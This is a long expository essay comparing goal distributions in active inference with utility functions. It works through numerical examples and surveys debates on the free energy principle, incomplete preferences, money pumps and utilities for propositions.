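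An active inference agent chooses the cue over the gamble only if its designer makes the penalty count for more than the prize. Suppose the logarithm of the goal probability is 1,000 higher at the prize than at a neutral place, and 1,000 lower at the penalty. The gains and losses cancel on average, and the agent is equally unsure of the prize's position at the cue and in an upper arm, so both have the same risk. Neither has any ambiguity, so expected free energy doesn't favour the cue. Da Costa and colleagues nevertheless credit expected free energy with the agent's caution. They note that a reward maximiser would become equally cautious if the penalty were $1,001, but object that choosing such numbers by hand is arbitrary and difficult. A designer who wants a cautious active inference agent has to make the same choice when writing g.

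## Is a goal distribution a utility function under another name?

A designer who writes a goal distribution g makes much the same choices as one who writes a utility function u. If an agent only minimizes expected surprise under g, then g and u are the same thing in different notation. But active inference also gives weight to gaining information, and some agents try to make the whole distribution of outcomes match g, and neither of these has an equivalent in expected utility.

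### Translating in both directions

Levine turns a goal distribution g into a utility function by setting u(x) = log g(x). A plan's expected surprise under g is then the negative of its expected utility, so the plan with the lowest expected surprise has the highest expected utility. The utility of a plan with several steps is the sum of log g(x) over those steps.

The translation back is

g(x) = exp(βu(x)) / Z

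where β is any positive number and Z is the sum of exp(βu(x)) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log g(x) = βu(x) − log Z. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or subtracting the same constant from each, never changes which plan is best, so the agent chooses as it did before. In the coat example, warm had a utility of 1 and cold a utility of 0. Setting β to 1 gives warm a goal probability of 0.73, and setting it to 1.39 gives 0.8. With either distribution, the agent takes the coat.

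Converting between utilities and goal distributions has limits. Levine assumes a finite number of possible observations. If there are infinitely many and the utility is bounded, exp(βu) never falls below some positive number, so Z is infinite and no such g exists. In the other direction, an outcome with a goal probability of zero has a utility of minus infinity, so any plan with a nonzero chance of it is infinitely bad. Levine's sum also covers only utilities that depend on observations and add up over time. A goal distribution over whole histories can express the task of pressing a different colour in each room, but Levine's sum can do so only if the observations include a record of the last press.

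Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, interprets the translation in terms of codes. The most efficient code for a model g describes state x in −log₂ g(x) bits, so probable states get short descriptions and improbable states get long ones. Suppose g gives a higher probability to a plot of land with a house on it than to one with a pile of lumber. Builders who turn the lumber into a house then shorten the plot's description in this code. Every expected-utility maximiser does the same for some code, so we can describe it as making the world look like a particular model. Wentworth thinks this makes a utility function more meaningful than a ranking of outcomes.

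### Exchanging beliefs and values

*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) traces such exchanges to the form of expected utility. Expected utility multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds the results, and multiplication gives the same result in either order.

Suppose that warm has a utility of 3 and cold a utility of 1. With a coat, the agent stays warm with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 2.8. Now we divide the utilities by their total, 4, to get 0.75 and 0.25, and multiply the probabilities by 4 to get 3.6 and 0.4. If we swap their roles, treating the first pair as probabilities and the second as utilities, the expected utility is still 2.8. Without the coat, the agent stays warm with probability 0.4, and the expected utility is 1.8 both ways. But the new "probabilities" are the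 same with or without the coat, while the new "utilities" depend on what the agent does. We can therefore undo the swap if we know that actions change how likely outcomes are, not how good they are.

A subtler exchange leaves no such clue. It is called a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. For an option with expected utility U, the new probabilities and utilities are

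p′ = p(1 + cu) / (1 + cU) and u′ = u / (1 + cu)

where c is a positive constant small enough to keep 1 + cu positive for every outcome. The option's new expected utility is U/(1 + cU). This rises with U, so all the options keep their order.

For example, an agent can choose between a room that is certain to be mild and a gamble with equal chances of a warm or cold room. If mild has a utility of 1, warm 3 and cold 0, the gamble's expected utility is 1.5 and the agent takes it. Rotating with c = 1/3 raises the gamble's probability of warmth to 2/3 and changes the utilities to 0.75, 1.5 and 0. The gamble's expected utility is now 1, which is still more than 0.75. So an agent that gives the gamble a 1/2 chance of warmth and values warmth three times as much as mildness makes the same choices as one that gives it a 2/3 chance and values warmth twice as much. Their choices alone cannot show which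 agent has which probabilities and utilities.

Rosas and colleagues treat the use of g in active inference as another such exchange, in which a utility becomes the logarithm of a probability.

### Control as inference

Control as inference is a way of writing rewards as probabilities in reinforcement learning. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes it as inferring sequences of events that fit both the system's dynamics and the desired outcomes. The paper counts active inference as a form of this method that needs no explicit reward function. But its agent has a distribution over preferred future observations, and the logarithm of that distribution can serve as a reward.

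According to Rosas and colleagues, *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) shows that the two approaches differ mainly in where reward enters the model. Active inference encodes reward as a prior over outcomes. In control as inference, the designer gives each step a yes-or-no "optimality variable" that is more likely to be "yes" when the reward is higher. The agent then assumes that all these variables are "yes" and infers its actions from that assumption.

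Suppose that the variable has probability 1 of being "yes" if the agent is warm and 1/4 if it is cold. The probability of "yes" is then 0.925 with the coat and 0.55 without it. If the agent initially considers both choices equally likely, conditioning on "yes" by Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.63 that it takes the coat. But the same inference makes the agent overoptimistic about the coat, because it raises the probability that the coat will keep it warm from 0.9 to 0.97.

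The usual objective for control as inference avoids this by keeping the original probabilities for chance events and inferring only the actions. The agent then takes the coat with probability 0.67. An active inference agent with a goal distribution of 0.8 for warm and 0.2 for cold takes it with the same probability if it has nothing to learn and picks each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is the plan's expected free energy. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from optimal control of a system that the agent observes only partly.

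### Matching a distribution

An agent that minimises KL(q‖g) tries to make its forecast q equal to g, and this is a different aim from maximising the expected value of log g. Let g be 0.8 for a warm room and 0.2 for a cold one, and suppose that the agent can choose any probability of warmth. With natural logarithms, which measure surprise in units called nats, some of its options are:

| Probability of warm | Expected utility, with u = log g | KL divergence from g |
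|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| 0.8 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.223 |
| 0 | −1.609 | 1.609 |

An expected-utility agent makes the room warm for certain. A matching agent, which minimises the KL divergence from g, leaves a one-in-five chance of cold, because this matches g exactly and gives a divergence of zero, while certain warmth gives 0.223 nats. A coin toss between warm and cold also gives 0.223 nats, so the matching agent is indifferent between the coin toss and certain warmth.

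Like the agent that Schwartenbeck and colleagues described, a matching agent maximises expected utility plus entropy. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) describes a matching agent as keeping the future as broad as possible while reaching its goals, and an expected-utility agent as making the future as narrow as possible. The difference matters most when g has several peaks. A matching agent spreads its outcomes over all of them, whereas an expected-utility agent that can choose freely goes to the highest.

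No utilities for "warm" and "cold" can reproduce the matching agent's choices, because those choices violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom. Under this axiom, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two an agent prefers. The matching agent prefers certain warmth to certain cold. Suppose a machine makes the room warm with probability 0.8 and the agent chooses between warm and cold the rest of the time. By the axiom, the agent should choose warmth again. But that would make warmth certain, which has a KL divergence of 0.223 from the goal distribution, while choosing cold matches the distribution exactly, so the agent chooses cold. Expected utility is linear in the probability of warmth, so it can't have its only maximum at 0.8, where the KL divergence is smallest.

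One could still score each option by its negative KL divergence and describe the agent as maximising that score. But the score applies to a whole distribution of outcomes and is not an average of the individual outcomes' utilities.

Wentworth describes how adding variables to the description of the outcome can remove the difference. Suppose the agent gets its 80 to 20 mixture by tossing a biased coin and heating the room only if it lands heads. Each outcome now includes both the temperature and the coin's result, and the coin is tossed even if the agent ignores it and always heats the room. The new goal distribution keeps 0.8 and 0.2 for the temperature and gives heads and tails equal probability, so neither result is preferred. Always heating the room now has a KL divergence of 0.416 and the mixture has 0.693, so the matching agent always heats the room. Both options include the coin's randomness,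 so they have the same entropy and differ only in expected utility.

Wentworth uses this to show that any expected-utility problem can be rewritten as a problem of matching a distribution. It also shows that matching g is a definite goal only once someone has decided what counts as part of the outcome. The agent's preferences about temperature were the same in both versions, but recording an irrelevant coin flip changed its choice.

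An agent that minimises expected free energy can choose either certain warmth or the mixture, depending on its model. If the coin is noise in the model, tossing it reveals nothing about the hidden state, and the agent chooses certain warmth. If the coin's result is part of the hidden state, the agent can learn it from the temperature. This information gain of 0.500 nats lowers the mixture's score to zero, so the agent prefers the mixture.

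### The scale of a goal

Doubling every utility doesn't change an expected-utility agent's choices. In the translation, however, it has the same effect as doubling β, and the goal distribution changes from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06. A matching agent would then make the room warm 94% of the time instead of 80%. As Wentworth points out, each utility function corresponds to a family of distributions, one for every positive β. An expected-utility agent's choices don't determine which one to use.

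The choice of β also decides how much the agent will give up for information. In the second version of the card example, in which getting nothing has a goal probability of 0.2, the lottery's expected surprise is 1.08 bits lower than the card's. This is more than the one bit of information on the card, so the agent plays the lottery. If the designer halves every utility, the gap falls to 0.54 bits and the agent looks at the card. An agent that maximised expected utility alone would play the lottery in both cases. Unlike a utility function, a goal distribution therefore specifies how much the agent values information relative to getting what it wants.

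An expected-utility agent can also seek information, but only because it can use the information later. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that requires less computation than working out what information will be worth. If a defender of utility functions added the information gained to the utility of each outcome, the utility of reading "left" on a card would depend on how strongly the agent already believed the food was on the left, so it would no longer be a utility for the observation alone.

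As β grows, the goal term increasingly dominates the information term. Rosas and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that, in the limit of very large β, minimising expected free energy gives the reward-maximising choice for an agent that looks one step ahead. The proof applies to worlds that the agent observes fully and whose dynamics it knows. Over longer periods, the method may not maximise reward, because the agent's plans are fixed sequences of actions. A recursive version fixes this by working out the agent's later choices for each possible outcome.

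### Does the new notation gain anything?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with a view to AI safety, thinks the rewriting mostly adds confusion. He accepts that the brain's cortex predicts what the senses will report and learns from its errors. But in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023) objects to the broader claim that anything that maintains itself can be described as minimising free energy. He argues that this principle is true by definition, so anything it implies can be derived from its premises without mentioning free energy. A result that follows logically from its premises can still be useful, as Noether's theorem is to physicists, but Byrnes has not found any claim about how the brain works that is easier to explain with the free energy principle.

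He offers a quiz about thermostats as evidence. In one question, two thermostats control the same heater, wired either so that both must call for heat or so that one is enough. With settings of 18°C and 20°C and a strong heater, the room stays near 18°C in the first arrangement and near 20°C in the second. This is easy to see if we think of the thermostats as switches, but we might expect 19°C if we think of them as two equally precise predictions. One could build a model that gives the right answer, but only after working out what the wiring does.

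His other example is a lizard that moves somewhere warm when it feels cold and somewhere cool when it feels hot. If its brain learns from rewards, he sees no benefit in adding that the lizard "predicts" a constant body temperature.

Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, answers that nobody has shown that the lizard's brain uses reinforcement learning, so neither description is the default. Finding the algorithm that best predicts the animal's behaviour is ordinary scientific work. He prefers active inference because it is more general. It becomes a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness when an agent's observations contain no random noise and its internal states exactly follow their most likely path. He also thinks a general theory will help us discuss future AI systems whose design we don't yet know, and that control theory alone is a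 poor guide to systems that engineers train rather than design in detail.

Generality is a weak reason to prefer active inference in the lizard's case. If both theories predict the same movements, the movements support both equally. Leventov makes a similar concession about DishBrain, a culture of neurons that researchers connected to the video game Pong. He first presents it as hard to understand without active inference, but grants in the comments that one could equally say the neurons perform reinforcement learning with added randomness, since the two are indistinguishable at that scale. An experiment could favour active inference only by testing something on which the theories differ, such as whether an animal gives up food for information it can never use.

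A commenter asked Leventov why the goal should not just be a utility function. He replied that a utility function must apply to observations, which are all an agent has, and that real goals are almost never sharp, so one ends up with a probability distribution anyway. But a utility function need not be sharp either. One that falls gradually as body temperature moves away from 37°C expresses the same graded preference as the corresponding g.

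Byrnes also argues that perception and action can't use the same algorithm, even if one equation covers both. The senses supply the correct answer when a sensory prediction fails, but nothing supplies the correct action when an action fails, so the agent has to learn by trial and error. This is a good objection where the agent doesn't know what its actions do. But the simple action rule of active inference already includes ∂x/∂a, the effect of the action on x, so the agent can use the prediction error to determine which way to correct. Leventov accepts that perception and action usually have separate mechanisms, but argues that they work together in one body and that it is useful to study the whole as well as the parts.

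Leventov finds the step from the free energy principle to active inference unconvincing, because the principle concerns beliefs about the present and a goal concerns the future. He therefore treats active inference as a theory that is merely inspired by the principle and has to assume the agent's preferences from the start. His view here is closer to Byrnes's than the titles of their posts suggest.

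### Can a desire be a kind of prediction?

The translation between g and u concerns formulas, but philosophers ask a related question about minds: can wanting something consist in predicting it? They often distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when one doesn't match the world. If I believe it is raining and it isn't, I should change my belief. But if I want a warm room and the room is cold, that gives me no reason to stop wanting warmth.

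The philosopher Andy Clark, among others, thinks a predictive theory can account for desires by treating them as optimistic, high-precision predictions. Clark, Van de Cruys and Friston used the same kind of predictions to answer the dark room problem.

In a section he added in December 2024, Byrnes objects that people can want something without expecting it, and vice versa. A patient may want to recover but expect to die, and a commuter may expect a traffic jam without wanting one. Byrnes calls this obvious and says it seems incompatible with the foundations of active inference.

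The objection applies directly to the simple action rule, under which a cold body that wants warmth more must also overestimate how warm it is. Taken literally, the rule implies that people's estimates of their own condition shift towards what they want just before they act, which experiments could test.

Planning agents, which keep q and g separate, can want what they don't expect. The patient's q assigns recovery a low probability, and g assigns it a high one. But then g is not a prediction in the ordinary sense. Byrnes describes an explicit prediction as a signal designed to approximate a later signal, and only q fits that description. An agent that wanted to make money would also use q rather than g to price bets. If q assigns warmth a probability of 0.4 and g assigns it 0.8, the agent would pay at most 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the room is warm.

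Intentions support the predictive view better than desires do. People who intend to stand up usually expect to do so, and Byrnes accepts that someone about to stand predicts the movement of their own head and muscles. But people can want to stand up yet stay seated, because they want something else more or believe that their legs won't hold them. To explain which desire becomes an intention, a predictive theory still needs a way to compare how much the person wants each outcome, and log g can provide one just as a utility function does.

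## Must a goal rank every possible outcome?

Utility functions and goal distributions both give every outcome a number, so an agent with either can compare any two outcomes. Ordinary goals don't seem to rank every outcome. Someone who wants to solve a puzzle knows what the solution looks like, but may have no opinion about which of two failed attempts is better. Several proposals define goals without requiring a full ranking. The main objection is that an agent with such goals will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.

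### Working backwards from an intended end

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of behaviour in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*. Reactive behaviour, such as a thermostat's, responds to the present without anticipating consequences. "Sentient" behaviour relies on the agent's predictions of what it will observe if it acts a certain way. They use the word in a narrow sense that doesn't imply feeling, and suggest that insects might qualify. Intentional behaviour, which they think mammals might show, aims at a particular final state that may be many steps away.

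Their intentional agent finds its way by working backwards from that state. Suppose it is in the second of five rooms in a row, intends to reach room 5, and can stay put or move one room at a time. It first lists the rooms from which it could be in room 5 one step later, which are 4 and 5. It then lists the rooms from which it could reach one of those in one step, which are 3, 4 and 5. The third list, made the same way, is 2, 3, 4 and 5. Since this list includes room 2, where the agent is, room 5 is three steps away. The agent's next step must lead to a room on the second list, and the only one it can reach is room 3. It adds a large penalty to any plan that leads elsewhere and otherwise chooses by expected free energy.

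The agent can make the lists quickly because they only record which moves are possible. Friston and colleagues tested the method on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves four balls between three towers to reach a target arrangement. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, and both evaluated only their next move. One preferred observations that resembled the target, and it solved only problems that needed four moves or fewer, probably because longer solutions often require moving balls out of place first. The other worked backwards from the target through the puzzle's 360 arrangements and solved every problem, including some that needed eight moves or more.

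Friston and colleagues also simulated DishBrain, the culture of neurons that learned to play Pong. In the simulation, a miss led to random input. The agent learned which states had this effect and avoided them because they were ambiguous. After missing the ball for about 150 steps, it managed rallies of up to seven hits. In a wider and lower box, where it had to start moving the paddle earlier, its rallies never exceeded four hits. When the researchers specified hitting the ball as its intended state, it played the harder game fluently after about three simulated minutes. The real neurons never played so steadily, which suggests to the researchers that the culture's behaviour was sentient but not intentional.

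Friston and colleagues say that nobody could have trained the neurons with rewards, because nobody knows what neurons in a dish find rewarding. But the experimenters decided that a miss would lead to noise, which made missing the outcome to avoid. In the harder simulation, the designers also chose the intended states.

They also deny that the intentional agent optimises a reward or cost, although their method assigns a high cost to leaving the shortest path. The backward lists sort the rooms by distance from the target, and a utility function that subtracts one unit per step would rank them in the same order. However, the agent works out this order from its goal and map, so whoever sets the goal only has to name the target.

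The method is less useful when actions have uncertain results, because it counts a move as possible whenever its probability exceeds some threshold. Suppose that one door leads straight to the target with probability 0.05 and otherwise into a pit with no exit. A second door leads to the target in two certain steps, through a corridor. With a threshold of 0.01, the target counts as one step away through the first door, so the agent risks the pit. With a threshold of 0.1, it takes the corridor. The threshold is a crude substitute for comparing a risky route with a slow one. Friston and colleagues intend the method only for agents with precise knowledge of states and the moves between them, and they accept that, by their definition, a baby cannot act intentionally.

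An intended end can also conflict with preferences about how to reach it. In another simulation, Friston and colleagues gave a target to an agent that had explored a maze and learned which squares were white and which were black. The agent preferred white squares. When this preference was mild, it took a shortcut across a black square. When the preference was strong, it became a hard constraint, and the planning method ruled out black squares however much distance they would save. The agent instead took a route of about 20 steps along white squares.

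### Models of the wanted world

Richard Ngo, who works on theories of agency, suggests that a goal can be detailed without ranking outcomes. His *On Goal-Models* (2026) describes a goal-model as the same kind of thing as a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate because he does not know exactly what a world-model is.

He describes utility functions as "global but shallow" because they typically score every possible world by a few simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. Goal-models are "local but deep". For example, an architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a sense of how its parts should fit together, and can see which changes would bring the building closer to this ideal. But she may be unable to score two very different cathedrals, or to say whether a 30% chance of one is better than a 50%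 chance of the other. Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions, and that great architects are great partly because they refuse to compromise. He compares them to a rocket that keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction, a process Demski's terms would class as control rather than selection.

This kind of steering works best near the goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course, but a school student who wants to become one first has to choose between plans by how likely they are to succeed. Ngo suggests that the standards for such choices come from another control process, in which people maintain an identity, such as "I'm a good person", by choosing goals that fit it.

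One commenter asked what makes some of these identities preferable to others. The reply was that people prefer identities that fit their earlier ones, and that this process starts from whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded. On this account, reward helps explain where a person's goals came from, but the person need not be pursuing reward now, since people can endure torture without giving up an identity.

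Another commenter compares a goal-model to a program and a utility function to a table of the program's outputs. We can sometimes work out the table from the program, at least for a limited range of inputs. The commenter thinks an agent needs something like the program when it discovers that something it valued doesn't exist. If the architect learns that her cathedral's patron saint never lived, a table scoring cathedrals by how well they honour him won't help her, but a model of what the building was for might suggest another dedication.

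A third comment returns to the problem of comparing outcomes. Someone who wants to see their family plans to visit Chicago and tries to book a flight, but trouble with the booking can make them reconsider the visit. If the flight costs $2,000, they have to weigh seeing their family against keeping the money, and a detailed picture of the reunion doesn't include how much it is worth to them.

### Goals that decide which differences matter

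A goal might also determine which outcomes an agent distinguishes. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, define a goal as Bowling and colleagues do, by preferences between probability distributions over histories, though they call the histories "experiences". The agent groups together all the distributions it likes equally, and each group is called a "telic state", from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

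*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) illustrates this with six routes to a park. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat all six as the same. Someone who also wants coffee has to separate the routes that pass a café from those that don't. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that we class different objects together because they serve the same purpose. On his view, various objects are cups because we can drink from them.

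An agent learns by changing its policy so that its experiences are more likely to fall into the group it wants. KL divergence measures how far the agent is from that group. Suppose a rat finds food on half of its runs through a maze, and the group it wants is the distributions with food on at least 80% of runs. The divergence between an 80% rate and the rat's 50% rate is 0.193 nats. The rat could still reach 80% by luck, but in a long series each further run multiplies the chance of this by about exp(−0.193), or 0.82. If the rat improves its policy and finds food on 70% of runs, the divergence falls to 0.026 and the factor rises to 0.97.

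The 2023 paper applies the framework to an experiment in which rats smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. The wells differed in how much they delivered and how soon. The goal that Amir, Niv and Langdon fitted to each rat was a weighted sum of its preferences for large amounts, short delays and the right-hand well. The weights on amount and delay were significantly larger than those for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight on the right-hand well was not. This supports the conclusion that rats want more sugar sooner, but it does not test whether they stop distinguishing between experiences that they like equally. A weighted sum of this kind is also already a utility function.

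The later paper describes a goal as a rank ordering, so the proposal still uses rankings. But grouping experiences doesn't require a complete ranking. If an agent neither preferred one of two experiences nor regarded them as equally good, the two experiences would belong to different groups.

Some of the agent's distinctions do not depend on its goal. Both papers take the possible actions and observations as given, and the 2025 paper also assumes a fixed model of the environment. For example, a walker who only wants to reach the park still has to notice that a bridge on one of the routes is closed.

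### Agents that choose their own goals

In all of these proposals, the agent already has a goal when it starts to plan. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could choose its own goals. His agent repeatedly picks a target state and gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it. It picks these targets using a higher-level objective that depends on its own condition. Gershman calls this objective a subjective function.

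The subjective function he studies is expected prediction error. The error here concerns reward, not observations, and it is positive when things go better than the agent predicted. When we add up the errors over a whole attempt, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave

U = V − V̂

where V is the reward that the agent will receive on average and V̂ is the reward that it predicts at the start.

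Suppose that an agent is learning to juggle, that each attempt ends in success or failure, and that we ignore any discount for delay. V is then the probability of success, and the agent has these options:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch one ball | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Juggle three balls | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Juggle ten balls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses three balls, whereas an agent that maximised V would keep catching one ball forever. Once the agent learns that it succeeds with three balls 60% of the time, U falls to zero for that goal too, and the agent looks for something new. Gershman also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, which makes the agent's choice depend on success as well as surprise. With α at 0.25, the agent still starts with three balls, which score 0.45 against 0.225 for one ball. After it learns its success rate, three balls score only 0.15, and it goes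 back to one.

One difficulty is that an agent would presumably have raised V̂ already if it knew that V was higher. Gershman assumes that V̂ stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the agent calculates its expected error. The agent therefore needs some other evidence about which goals will exceed its predictions.

Gershman argues that declaring everything rewarding would not work for an agent that chooses its own rewards, because the agent would come to predict those rewards and its prediction error would fall to zero.

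Gershman connects the theory to experiments with four- and five-year-olds. When an experimenter asked the children to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one they could reach easily. When the experimenter suggested making a game of it, they tended to go for pencils they had to jump for. In a similar task, children told to fetch stickers from a box walked straight to it, while most of those invited to play followed a spiral on the floor. Gershman thinks the children at play chose goals with less predictable results, from which they could learn more, and then pursued those goals efficiently. The experiments fit this explanation, but the children may also have jumped just because they enjoy it.

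The agent still ranks its possible goals by a single number. Gershman points out that one could rewrite his two-level problem as an ordinary reward problem by treating the agent's internal state as part of the state of the world. Unusually, the ranking changes as the agent learns, without anyone having to revise it. Gershman has not yet turned the theory into a practical algorithm.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

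The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem specifies when an agent's preferences amount to a utility function. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. Levine lists its four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent regards at least one as at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
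- Continuity: very small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them.

If the agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that L is at least as good as M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes ω. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and its unit, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

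To see where the numbers come from, suppose Ngo's architect prefers her ideal cathedral to a plain church and a plain church to a ruin. We give the ideal cathedral a utility of 1 and the ruin 0. We offer her a choice between a guaranteed plain church and a gamble that produces the ideal cathedral with probability p and a ruin otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, the plain church has a utility of 0.7.

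An architect who refuses to compromise may have no such p. She may prefer any chance of the ideal cathedral to the certainty of a plain church. She then prefers the gamble at every p above zero and the church at zero, which violates continuity. Or, over a range of probabilities, she may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good, which violates completeness. Ngo's remark that such questions are the wrong ones to ask fits the second case better.

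The theorem does not show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, or that they should. The usual argument that they should is that people who violate the axioms can lose money and get nothing in return.

### Money pumps

Suppose someone prefers a red coat to a blue one, a blue coat to a green one, and a green coat to a red one. She owns the red coat. She pays a dollar to swap it for the green one, another dollar to swap green for blue, and a third to swap blue for red. She now has the coat she started with and three dollars less, and a trader can repeat the process for as long as her preferences and money last. Levine suggests that competition may remove agents like this, leaving agents that behave as if they maximised a utility function.

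An agent that knew all three offers were coming could refuse one. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore requires a money pump to make the agent pay for something it could have kept for free, even when the agent knows in advance which choices it will face.

In one such case, a shop makes the customer three offers in turn, and she leaves with the first coat she accepts. She can buy the red coat for a dollar. If she declines, she can have the blue coat for free. If she declines that too, she can choose between the green coat and the red coat, both free. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would choose green at the last step, since she prefers it to red. She would therefore take blue at the second step, since she prefers it to green. So her choice at the first step is between paying a dollar for red and getting blue for free. If she prefers red to blue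 by more than a dollar, she pays, although she could have had the red coat for free by declining the first two offers.

This is a good argument against cyclic preferences, at least for agents that reason backwards in this way. Experiments sometimes find that people's choices form cycles. Amir, Niv and Langdon reply that people may judge distributions of experiences from small random samples, which can produce cyclic choices even if their underlying preferences are not cyclic.

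But ruling out cycles is not enough to produce a full ranking, because a person can have no cycles in her preferences and still leave some pairs of options unranked.

### Do gaps in a ranking cost anything?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the common claim that certain theorems prove agents must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies, which leave them worse off than another available strategy. He argues that none of the theorems usually cited proves this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for instance, does not cover what happens to agents that violate its axioms.

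A committee's preferences can leave some outcomes unranked. Suppose a bishop and a mason must agree on a design for a cathedral, and the committee prefers one design to another only when both members do. Both prefer a spire of good stone to one of cheap stone, but the bishop prefers either spire to a dome, while the mason prefers the dome to either spire. The committee then prefers the good spire to the cheap one, but has no preference between the dome and either spire.

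This differs from indifference. If the committee thought the dome exactly as good as the good spire, it would have to prefer the dome to the cheap spire.

The gap seems to expose the committee to a money pump. It starts with plans for the good spire. Somebody offers the dome instead, and the committee may accept because it has no preference between the two. Somebody then offers the cheap spire in place of the dome, and the committee may accept again. It now has a design that both members think is worse than the good spire.

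Thornley answers that an agent should never choose an option that is worse than one it previously turned down. The committee gave up the good spire, so it must refuse the cheap one and keep the dome. This rule never forces the committee to act against a preference, because it has no preference between the dome and the cheap spire.

The committee now behaves as if it ranked the dome above the cheap spire, but this depends on the order of the offers. A committee that started with the dome could accept the cheap spire without breaking the rule, so two committees with the same preferences can end up with different designs. We could fit a utility function over whole histories to each of them, as we could to any policy, but no ranking of the three designs alone would explain both committees' choices.

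The rule also works only if the committee remembers what it has turned down, and it does not help a committee that is too cautious. Suppose the committee has plans for the cheap spire and can exchange them for the dome, then the dome for the good spire. If it makes only exchanges that both members want, the bishop blocks the first, and the committee never gets the good spire, which both members prefer to the cheap one. To avoid this, the committee has to evaluate the two exchanges as a single plan.

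*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, presents a different problem for incomplete preferences. It starts from the principle that if one option never does worse than another, you should not prefer the other. It argues that, for agents with incomplete preferences, any plausible decision theory that obeys this principle will violate transitivity and so expose them to money pumps. According to the paper, these pumps are more serious than the ones that directly exploit gaps in preferences.

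A simple case shows the conflict. An architect has no preference between a contract for a spire and one for a dome, even if either comes with an extra dollar. Somebody tosses a coin to decide which contract goes in the left envelope and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the left. Before the dollar was added, each envelope had the same even chance of holding either contract. The dollar surely makes the left envelope better, so by transitivity she should prefer it. But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between a spire with a dollar and a dome, and if it landed tails, it is between a dome with a dollar and a spire. She has no preference in either case, so by the principle she should not prefer the left envelope.

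She could keep transitivity by giving up the principle. That seems reasonable here, since most people would take the dollar. But it shows that gaps in a ranking affect how an agent should deal with uncertainty, even if they cause it no losses in a sequence of trades.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* calls completeness a reasonable assumption and challenges Thornley to describe a concrete case of a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Committees are a partial answer, since many do useful work. It is harder to say whether they would do better with complete preferences. A complete ranking would have to settle how much the bishop's wishes count against the mason's, and the two may not be able to agree on that.

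### Utilities for propositions

A utility function normally assigns a number to each complete world, one in which every question has an answer. No real agent can represent even one such world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that utility can instead attach to propositions, such as "the cathedral is finished", which leave most questions open.

He builds on the theory of Jeffrey and Bolker, in which more than one pair of probability and utility functions can represent the same preferences. In this theory, the value of a proposition A is an average over the ways in which it could be true. For any other proposition B,

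V(A) = [P(A and B) V(A and B) + P(A and not B) V(A and not B)] / P(A)

Suppose the architect thinks the cathedral has a 0.3 chance of being finished with a spire, which she values at 10, and a 0.2 chance of being finished without one, which she values at 5. The value of "the cathedral is finished" is then (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5)/0.5, or 8. But she can also value finishing the cathedral at 8 before she has thought about spires at all. When she does think about them, to satisfy the equation, she must either give the two cases values whose probability-weighted average is 8 or revise the 8.

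Valuing propositions directly also helps with goals whose failure no finite stretch of history can confirm. Suppose the architect wants somebody to finish the cathedral, however long it takes. A program that calculated a world's utility by reading its history year by year could confirm that someone had finished the building. If nobody ever did, the program would run forever without returning a zero. The architect can avoid this calculation by assigning a probability and a value to the proposition that somebody eventually finishes the cathedral.

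In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, an agent's preferences between propositions are complete, but the agent can have a goal without first working out the value of every possible world.

### Bargaining among goals

An agent might also contain several conflicting goals. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), Ngo proposes thinking of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, each with its own beliefs and goals, that make decisions by bargaining. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo similarly suggests that a world-model may consist of many partial models that sometimes conflict, and that the important question is how they produce a single prediction.

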